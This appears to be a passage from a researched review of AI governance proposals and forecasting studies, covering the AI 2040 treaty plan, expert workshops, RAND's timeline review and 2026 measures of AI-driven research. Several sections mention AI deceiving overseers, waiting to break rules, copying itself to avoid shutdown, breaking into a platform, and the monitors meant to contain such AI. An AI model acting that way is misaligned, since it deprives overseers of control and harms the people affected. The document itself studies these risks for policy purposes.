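- The longer people wait, the longer they live with dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

The first three explain why the group does not simply want to stop. It wants to hold AI for several years at a level where it can do alignment research but cannot escape from a guarded data centre. Billions of copies could then do more alignment research than people ever could.

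This depends on whether such a level exists. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the group's proposed stopping point as AI that can automate both AI development and continuing technical safety work, but calls the explanation for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". AI may be much better at making AI more capable than at the conceptual parts of alignment, where answers are hard to check. By the time AI could do the safety work, it might also be able to speed up AI development enormously, and holding it at that level would then be much more dangerous.

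In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agrees that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophical questions, and wishes the group had thought about this more carefully. The author replies that many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for many years and would hopefully make progress. That progress would depend on somebody knowing how to use the extra time.

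### Whether governments would agree

The authors expected readers to doubt that China would accept the deal, and spent much of their effort on this point. They argue that the Chinese government shares the American government's worries about disruption and loss of control, and that it has an additional reason to sign because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

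The same argument makes the deal less attractive to the United States, which would give up its lead. The authors assume from the start that the United States acts wisely, so the scenario is not evidence that an American president would sign. Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard. He argues that anyone who proposes banning data centres, or removing safety rules to compete with China, should be able to explain where their policy leads and why the result would be better. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready.

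A crisis can make governments accept policies they had dismissed, but it also leaves little time for negotiation, and this plan needs new monitoring equipment and a worldwide count of chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favours starting with regulation in the United States and then inviting China to join. American rules would not need China's consent, and they would give inspectors and companies some practice. They would also slow American developers before anything bound their Chinese rivals, an objection the joint deal was designed to avoid.

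Another demand, publishing all AI research, would require companies to give away their most valuable secrets, which *Total research transparency would be nice* considers politically very difficult. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, reads the scenario as testing the claim that governance must rest on a treaty about computing power, not on voluntary promises by AI companies. A weaker version that companies find acceptable might not work if the claim is right, but if it is wrong, governments could get much of the benefit from less demanding rules.

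### If algorithms improve or the deal breaks

Plan A relies heavily on controlling chips. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would require them to publish it. The critic proposed instead restricting AI research to people with security clearance and punishing anyone who spread new findings.

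The plan does try to slow improvements in algorithms. The two governments steer companies towards progress through more computing power, which inspectors can see, and publishing new discoveries removes much of the profit from them. Kokotajlo replied to the critic that secrecy would have its own drawbacks, because the public and outside scientists could no longer judge whether an AI system was safe. He was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them and could reduce these drawbacks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly use it against the other.

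The disagreement depends on how likely a sudden breakthrough is. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. One participant in the other discussion estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. But the plan has to hold for more than a decade, so even a small yearly chance of a breakthrough matters. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one in twelve years is about 31%.

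Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapses late, the countries will have far more computing power and far more capable AI than they do today, so the new race to superintelligence would be much faster than one that started now. Forethought points out that this matters little to someone who thinks today's race will almost certainly end in extinction, but a great deal to someone who thinks the risk is 10%.

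For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the deal holds and 60% if it breaks. If the risk without any deal is 50%, signing reduces the risk as long as the chance of a breakdown is below about 83%. If the risk without a deal is 10%, signing reduces it only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 14%. Two people could therefore agree on how the deal would work and still disagree about whether to sign it, because they estimate the risk without a deal differently.

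The authors propose deterrence, which they call "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down, so neither could expect to win a new race. Nuclear deterrence has worked in a similar way so far, but the threat would have to be believable, and a false alarm could trigger an attack on the data centres that both economies would by then depend on.

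### The case for a longer halt

Some critics would accept the treaty but use it to stop AI development for much longer. AI 2040 includes this option as Plan S. In the discussion of the announcement, a person who had worked on the project for many months preferred either a version of Plan S that gains more than 25 years or a variant of Plan A with strict limits on the supply of chips. They thought the variant could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Plan A itself lets countries build many more data centres.

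The group's main argument against a long halt is that the treaty would probably fail before anyone had solved the problem, leaving the world where it started. A complete halt would also make cheating more valuable, because a country with a secret AI project might gain an advantage that nobody could match, whereas under Plan A its rivals would have excellent AI of their own.

Supporters of a longer halt reply that people could use the time to make themselves wiser, for instance by developing ways to increase human intelligence. Kokotajlo doubts this could happen soon enough. He thinks it would take more than 30 years, and probably more than 60, to raise the intelligence of the whole population substantially. If only a few people were enhanced, they might build superintelligence faster. He sees other benefits in waiting, such as better public understanding of AI and better monitoring tools,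 but no guarantee that the world would be better prepared.

He still concedes that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. Which plan is better depends largely on how hard alignment is. If human-level AI could solve it in five years, a long halt would waste time while the treaty weakened. If the solution needs several decades of human thought, Plan A would bring the world close to superintelligence long before it was ready.

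### What inspectors cannot learn about an AI's goals

Inspectors can count chips, read published research and observe which models a company trains, but they can't determine a model's goals by examining it. AI 2027 illustrates this problem with Agent-3, whose behaviour in tests could mean that it has adopted OpenBrain's rules, that it will behave differently when circumstances change, or that it is waiting for an opportunity to break the rules. Even perfect compliance with the treaty would not show which explanation is right.

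Plan A therefore relies on control until the late 2030s. The two countries keep AI in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report suspicious behaviour to people. Developers keep its reasoning readable because they no longer have to give this up to stay ahead. Researchers build deliberately misaligned models under strict security to test whether such models could escape. Alexander thinks these measures could work for AI at the level of top human experts but not for superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at expert level.

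Control can't justify the last step, because an AI with the final say over nuclear weapons is no longer under control in the same sense, so by then the countries must have good evidence that its goals are right. In the best case, Alexander writes, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that people can correct it. Nobody knows whether such a proof is possible. He treats 2040 as a date chosen partly for the story, and would let the AI take until 2100 to make sure superintelligence is safe. But that extra time would come only after the handover. Before it, the treaty may be weakening and a secret project may be catching up, so governments will be under growing pressure to declare the AI aligned on incomplete evidence.

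In *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, Jerome thinks Plan A's greatest weakness is the conduct of the people in charge. Inspectors may find clear signs of danger, and leaders may still explain them away. This happens in the race ending of AI 2027, where OpenBrain's leaders know that their AI has lied and carry on. Jerome praises the plan's verification system but wants to add a standard of behaviour for the decision-makers. Published research would help somewhat, because the other government and outside scientists would see the same evidence and could demand a halt. Plan A would still need leaders who were willing to stop when stopping required a large sacrifice, and the scenario makes that easier by giving the United States wise leaders.

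## Workshops and conditional questions about what policy would change

*AI 2040* describes one imagined future under a single policy, a treaty between the United States and China. Other groups have asked experts how particular policies and events would change their expectations about AI. An early meeting produced only arguments, but two later projects attached probabilities to the answers.

### The Foresight Institute's meeting in 2017

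In August 2017 the Foresight Institute brought 22 people to San Francisco because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. They came from AI companies, safety research groups and digital rights organisations. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that their estimates of the time until AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. Participants who answered zero either used a broad definition, under which human civilisation is already a superintelligence, or believed that some primitive AGI already existed. Participants gave considerable weight to dates more than 25 years away, but many also gave significant weight to earlier ones, and the group did not dismiss an arrival within five to ten years.

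The group was sceptical of all these numbers. People in a small field repeat one another's estimates, so one person's guess can look like a consensus. Dates also depend on what researchers and governments do, and a confident forecast may lead them to think they have no influence. Participants therefore preferred safety work that would help whether AGI came early or late. They thought any extra effort should go to work that matters if AGI comes early, because that work is more urgent and may still be useful later.

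They could not find a policy on pace that suited every arrival date. Some arguments favoured speed. A later AGI would run on more powerful hardware, which might let it improve itself before anyone could intervene, and a careful developer who finished first might stop a reckless one. In favour of delay, the researcher Eric Drexler proposed supplying AI as many specialised services, which could postpone AGI until it was safe. The recommended arrival dates ranged from "never" to "as soon as possible".

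Participants spent much of the meeting on dangers that exist under any timeline, including weak cybersecurity. Even an aligned AGI would be dangerous if an attacker could reprogram it. Participants also discussed cooperation between the great powers. Some researchers believed that much technical safety work has to wait until developers know what kind of system they are building. On this view, an early agreement between rivals would help alignment by letting them slow down at that point and do the work.

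### The Metaculus workshop and its four scenarios

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to find out which policies would do most to reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on two uncertainties. One was how fast AI would take off, and whether one system or many would lead. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

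| Scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | After some minor disasters, society limits AI to roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit through laws and institutions |
| Gatekeeper | An international non-governmental body controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and the human population starts to fall |
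| Crash on Takeoff | A company secretly uses AI to improve itself, people lose control in 2029, and humanity is extinct by 2030 |

Both cooperative scenarios end well and both competitive ones end badly, so the organisers had assumed the value of cooperation before anyone made a forecast. The Future of Life Institute had also just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models.

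Experts then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these, matched about twenty of them with possible actions by the US government or AI companies, and turned them into questions. Each team combined technical experts and policy experts with at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, gives their median forecasts:

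| Condition | Outcome | Chance if the condition holds | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US restricts models' access to their own programming interfaces | AI agents improve themselves recursively | 67% | 90% |
| The US does this and also bans the open release of powerful models | AI agents improve themselves recursively | 60% | 90% |
| The US limits computing power | More than ten developers are near the frontier in 2030 | 68% | 51% |
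| AI causes a "moderate catastrophe" | The US limits computing power by 2025 | 30% | 10% |

Participants were most optimistic about the first two policies. They were responding to a worry from that spring, when programmers had begun connecting language models to software that let the models call themselves repeatedly. The restrictions would stop a model from using those calls to improve the software around it.

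Participants gave the first restriction only a 7% chance by 2027. Their forecasts imply an 88% chance of recursive self-improvement overall, which would fall to about 79% if campaigners raised the chance of the restriction to 50%. The forecasts measure the restriction's effect on one route to danger, though, and someone who thinks this kind of self-improvement is harmless would see no reduction in risk.

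Participants expected limits on computing power to hold back the leading companies, so more rivals would catch up and the race might intensify. They still thought slower progress would outweigh this effect.

### What the United States had done by December 2026

Participants thought the US was unlikely to take action before 2027 that would reduce existential risk by more than a trivial amount. They gave limits on computing power a 15% chance by 2027. The forecast has mostly held up at the federal level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law by early December.

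Participants did worse on reporting rules, giving a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after the workshop's results came out, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The workshop also had no question about measures like the government's suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

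Some states have acted where Congress has not. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the forecast period ends. Whether California's law counts as meaningful depends on how much these requirements reduce risk.

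The workshop's participants expected an incident to make action more likely. They counted a disaster as a moderate catastrophe if it led even one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since then the White House has obtained promises from companies, but no binding rules. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The participants may still prove right if Congress passes the bills before it, but a single incident can't show how much incidents raise the chance of regulation.

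### How conditional trees work

The workshop's organisers chose which policies to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts which future events would most change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee:

1. estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as a population below 5,000;
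2. named events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, that would greatly raise this estimate;
3. chose the best one and gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened;
4. repeated this for one or two later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened.

The result is a tree that connects near-term events to a distant outcome. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, one expert worried that AI systems would lock people out of some important part of life. The final question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keep 5% of voters out of a national election.

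The researchers then picked a small set of questions for closer study. Eight superforecasters rated them all, and 11 experts each rated a few. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at about 17%. The experts were not a representative sample of their field, because the researchers found them through their own funder and the effective altruism movement.

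### A worked example

For each question, raters estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues used these numbers to calculate the "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to move their forecast. They measured each move from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q* with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

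D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance that AI systems would lock people out at 0.5%. If this happened, the superforecaster would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, to 10%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Half of the original risk comes from worlds in which the event happens, because 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%. If it doesn't happen, the risk falls to about 0.05%.
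2. The move from 0.1% to 10% has a value of 0.367. The move from 0.1% to 0.05% has a value of 0.00015.
3. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.00198.
4. If this person could learn for certain whether AI will cause extinction, the expected value would be 0.00791. The question therefore scores 25% of the maximum.

The average score for this question among the eight superforecasters was 3.55%, the highest for any question about 2030. Without this person, it would have been about 0.5%. In a quick version of the survey two months earlier, the same person's answers gave a score of only 1.8%.

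### Alignment, incidents and regulation compared

The table shows average scores, as percentages of the maximum, for questions about alignment, incidents, regulation and pace. Some questions have ratings only from the superforecasters.

| Question | Mainly about | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly | Incident | 6.34% | – |
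| By 2030, AI systems lock many people out of money, voting or movement | Incident | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | Incident, control | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | Alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2070, AI spending is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | Alignment, politics | 0.54% | 10.19% |
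| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Alignment | 0.28% | – |
| By 2050, the US limits the computing power available to companies or individuals | Regulation | 0.13% | – |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Pace | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2040, a machine matches graduate students in a broad test | Pace | 0.14% | 4.19% |

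The superforecasters would learn most from visible harm, and the experts from whether anyone had aligned AGI. However, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant, and only four to six experts rated each question. The experts also generally gave higher scores to questions with later end dates, perhaps because by 2070 they would know much more about how the century was turning out. The two alignment questions they rated highest both run to 2070, so the date may explain part of their scores.

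The first alignment question is ambiguous too, because "no aligned AGI exists" is also true if there is no AGI at all. This is probably why superforecasters who imagined it was true lowered their estimate of the risk by about a fifth on average.

Regulation's low score is weak evidence that regulation would make little difference. The question came from Metaculus and covers only general limits on computing power, so a law requiring a licence for dangerous models would not count. Only the superforecasters rated it, and they already thought the risk was tiny. Governments also tend to regulate when AI looks dangerous, so news of a limit could both raise and lower estimates of the risk, and the two effects could cancel out.

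Unlikely events also score low on this measure, however much good they would do. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a treaty would eliminate it, but gives the treaty only a 1% chance of happening. The treaty would score 0.3% of the maximum, though campaigners might still reasonably devote their lives to it. The scores help people decide which events to watch for, but choosing a policy requires knowing how far it would lower the risk and what it would cost.

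McCaslin and colleagues showed that interviews can improve forecasting questions. When superforecasters judged questions about 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular ones from forecasting platforms.

### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagreed

All eight superforecasters had already debated AI risk at length in another of the institute's projects. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read the same background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

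Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change came from outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

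Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that very capable AI was likely, and both had a median forecast of about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

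One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress produced no such ability. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

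The groups still disagreed about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Policymakers may therefore face a long delay if they want the two sides to agree on a probability before acting.

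The worried group and the sceptics gave closer forecasts when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many sceptics also found their own forecasts alarming. One wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death called for the same policy response. People can therefore support the same precautions even when their probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

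### The Federation of American Scientists on acting under uncertainty

The organisers of a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 took a similar view of timelines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion among about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society. Participants included the Democratic members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. The Future of Life Institute partnered on the event and helped pay for it.

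Participants considered forecasts of AGI within this decade and in ten to twenty years, as well as the view that the concept is too vague or too remote to deserve attention. They broadly agreed that this uncertainty was a reason to plan early. They also wanted officials to watch for specific abilities, such as automating much of AI research or working alone for long periods, instead of waiting for someone to declare that AGI had arrived.

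They favoured "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whatever the date turned out to be. The Federation of American Scientists drew up six options from the discussion, without asking participants to endorse them:

- Define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on warning signs.
- Give the government the ability to test models itself, and set safety standards for high-risk uses.
- Plan and rehearse responses to misuse, loss of control and escalation between countries.
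- Create trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents.
- Set up a central office to coordinate the government's work on AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
- Coordinate with allies, especially those that supply chips and other hardware.

Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, because private companies in several countries do most of the work and share much of it openly. They also questioned whether the United States and China were racing toward the same goal. They thought China was concentrating on spreading existing AI through its industries, and that competition between companies influenced the pace of development more than governments did.

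None of the six options would slow AI development or require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The no-regrets test helps explain this, and a similar test kept measures to slow AI out of the Centre for Future Generations' twenty policies. Preparation is easier to justify than a limit that may prove unnecessary, but its value depends on what officials do with it. If government testers found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, they would have the kind of demonstration that the sceptics in the 2023 debate said would change their minds. The Federation's options do not settle whether the government could then stop the model's release.

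## RAND's review of which decisions depend on the date

The participants in the Capitol forum preferred actions that would be useful whenever AGI arrived. In a RAND review published on 24 March 2026, Sarma and colleagues work out in more detail which policies meet that test, and which make sense only if AGI is near or only if it is far away. They examine how others forecast AGI, why the forecasts differ, and what governments should do if experts never agree, but make no forecast of their own.

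### How RAND produced the review

Language models drafted most of the text. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, and the models wrote drafts from what they had learned in training. The human authors checked the drafts, added recent publications and sent passages back for revision dozens of times. They found references to papers that did not exist, misattributed quotations, and passages that confused distinct concepts or overstated the certainty of a source's claims. Sarma and colleagues disclose this and describe the result as a synthesis of published work, not a systematic review or new research.

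Two errors remained in RAND's review after the checks. The summary says that full automation of labor, one of AI Impacts' two milestones, requires economic deployment, but the survey asked only when people could build the machines. A later chapter describes the AI Impacts survey using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers most professions, although the survey asked about every task. Both errors make the two milestones look more different than they were, so the definitions wrongly seem to explain the 69-year gap between them.

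### Whether current methods can reach AGI

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement about dates. People who share a definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues trace these differences to three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it helps to build its successors.

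Developers have improved language models largely by using more computing power and more data. The gains have followed patterns called scaling laws, in which each doubling of an input improves performance by a similar proportion. Optimists see no reason for these patterns to break at any particular scale. They expect today's methods, with modest improvements and tools such as search, to be enough for AGI.

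Critics such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argue that language models do not understand how the world works and cannot plan. Some critics add that current systems could not invent the methods that would replace them. If they are right, automating today's AI research would not bring AGI much closer, because people would still have to make the decisive discovery.

Both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so higher scores can't settle the question. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost at least $10 billion to train, ten times the upper end of training costs when they wrote. If those models handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks well, the optimists' case becomes stronger. But researchers would need tests that distinguish real generalisation from clever recombination of training data, and designing such tests is an unsolved problem, according to the review.

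### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Some people expect AGI to spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and they think AGI could also remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for instance by adapting itself to each workplace. Others expect slow change because of safety approvals, legal liability and the time it takes to reorganise a company. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing industries.

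Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend a version of the second view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. The essay announces a research organisation, STABL, to study the obstacles. Two of STABL's founders had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

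The essay sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and the obstacles. AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years see the potential but often ignore the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues say the same of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep professions and procedures as they are. STABL's founders want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

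One example is medicine. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years however many drugs AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations. Their argument also weakens forecasts that AI will spread slowly because past technologies did, since AI will spread faster than they did if reformers remove the obstacles.

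Kapoor and colleagues consider alignment only one of many safety defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

However, slow adoption protects society only from dangers that depend on adoption. Even if hospitals adopt AI cautiously, a dangerous model could still escape from the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues note that some researchers find rapid progress inside AI companies particularly worrying when the wider economy changes slowly, because outsiders would see few signs of the progress.

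### How fast AI improves once it helps to build AI

The researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research gradually, first slightly, then modestly and then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. The change would still be fast, since he expects the economy to double in size within four years before it ever doubles within one.

Others think AI could compress years of progress into months or weeks, mostly inside AI companies. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress even after AI has automated research, so superintelligence might take another decade or more.

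In mid-2026 METR tested how much AI could contribute on its own. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made highly efficient. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. People need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% speedup, so AI was competitive only for small improvements. The test is weaker evidence about companies where AI and researchers work together on problems nobody has optimised yet.

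### How the answers produce familiar positions

Sarma and colleagues show how particular combinations of answers lead to well-known views about AGI:

| Position | Are current methods enough? | What follows | Expected date | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | AI spreads fast and speeds up its own development | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety |
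| Paradigm-shift advocate, more optimistic | Only with some new ideas | Gradual improvement; uncertain spread | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch for signs |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, more sceptical | No | Too early to say | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI and avoid preparing too much |
| Economic sceptic | Perhaps | AI spreads slowly, whatever happens inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to effects on jobs as they appear |

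The review places *AI 2027* in the first row. Kapoor and colleagues are closest to the economic sceptics in what they expect, but they want to reform institutions before harm occurs.

The table omits a combination of views that matters for policy. Someone might think that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, but that AI will improve explosively after that discovery. This person could share the sceptics' late median date and still reject their advice not to over-prepare, because the discovery might come with little warning.

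### The costs of preparing too early and too late

Advocates of early preparation often argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If governments prepare for AGI in the 2030s and it arrives in 2050, they will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway. But if they prepare for 2050 and it arrives in the early 2030s, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards.

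Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on preparations that would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss if AGI arrived early. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival exceeded 2%. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, any chance above 0.02% would be enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any level of precaution.

Preparation can also do harm. Strict rules may hold back open-source developers, stop people from using AI for defence and favour large companies that can afford to comply. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend looking first for measures that are useful on any timeline.

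### Where alignment, security, evaluation and regulation belong

The review distinguishes policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that depend on the date. It also considers what evidence should prompt action. The table combines the two:

| Measure | Does it depend on the date? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, which includes alignment | No | Now |
| Testing of AI systems and technical expertise in government | No | Now |
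| Forums for international coordination | No | Now |
| Security against dangerous capabilities | Plan for the shorter plausible timelines | When a capability first appears, before release |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Yes, they assume AGI is near | Review as evidence arrives |
| Support for AI research, skills and computing | No, according to RAND | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | Waiting assumes AGI is further away | When jobs or wages change, with programmes ready beforehand |

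Alignment research is worth starting now, but some individual projects may not be. Sarma and colleagues favour investments in institutions because these stay useful even if the technology changes. A technique for checking a language model's written reasoning could become useless if AGI does not reason in words. Work on current models deserves priority if AGI is near, but basic theory and training more researchers may be better investments if it is decades away.

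RAND's sorting also doesn't show how much to spend. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share understates the effort. A government can't judge from either the figure or RAND's sorting whether 6% is enough.

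On security, Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before a company sells it. Testers therefore need access before release. The review doesn't classify control over companies' internal AI agents separately, but the same reasoning applies. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, but only about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person.

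Some regulatory decisions, such as whether to set strict limits on new models, depend on when AGI will arrive. But a law that gives government testers access to models would be useful whatever the date, because it would help officials find out how near AGI is.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, supports "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specific safeguards if its AI develops a specific dangerous ability. This avoids having to choose a date, because the safeguards apply whether the ability appears next year or in 2040. He compares these commitments to early versions of a product, which companies can release in rough form and improve. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that writes its own conditions can weaken them. Legislators could put the same conditions into law, though a rough first version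 would then be harder to revise.

RAND's claim that support for AI research doesn't depend on the date is the least convincing part of its sorting, because such support may bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the US government and treat keeping its lead in AI as a goal. Someone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely would not consider such support safe on any timeline. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

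### The triggers compared with late 2026

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reassess their plans. For example, planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Whether AI has passed the second trigger depends on the meaning of "substantially". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's own research and development its model Claude performs. The figures for August 2026 were:

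- Claude led 26% of the work, which means it could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. In February the share was below 1%.
- Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of tasks under close direction.
- Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

Anthropic passed the 50% mark some time ago if collaboration between staff and AI counts. If only work led by AI counts, the company was about halfway to that mark and would pass it in early 2027 if the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month. These figures come from one company, and Claude helped produce them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and used a separate Claude model to rate how automated they were.

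A high share of automation doesn't prove that progress has sped up, because companies may need more automation just to keep their old pace if improvements become harder to find. METR, which reviewed the results with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is a good reason to reassess a long timeline, even if Claude leads only a quarter of the work.

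The software trigger is harder to check. A project of two working weeks takes about 80 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test could not establish the model's upper limit. By May a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached about 16 hours, at the edge of what METR could measure (fasterplease, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

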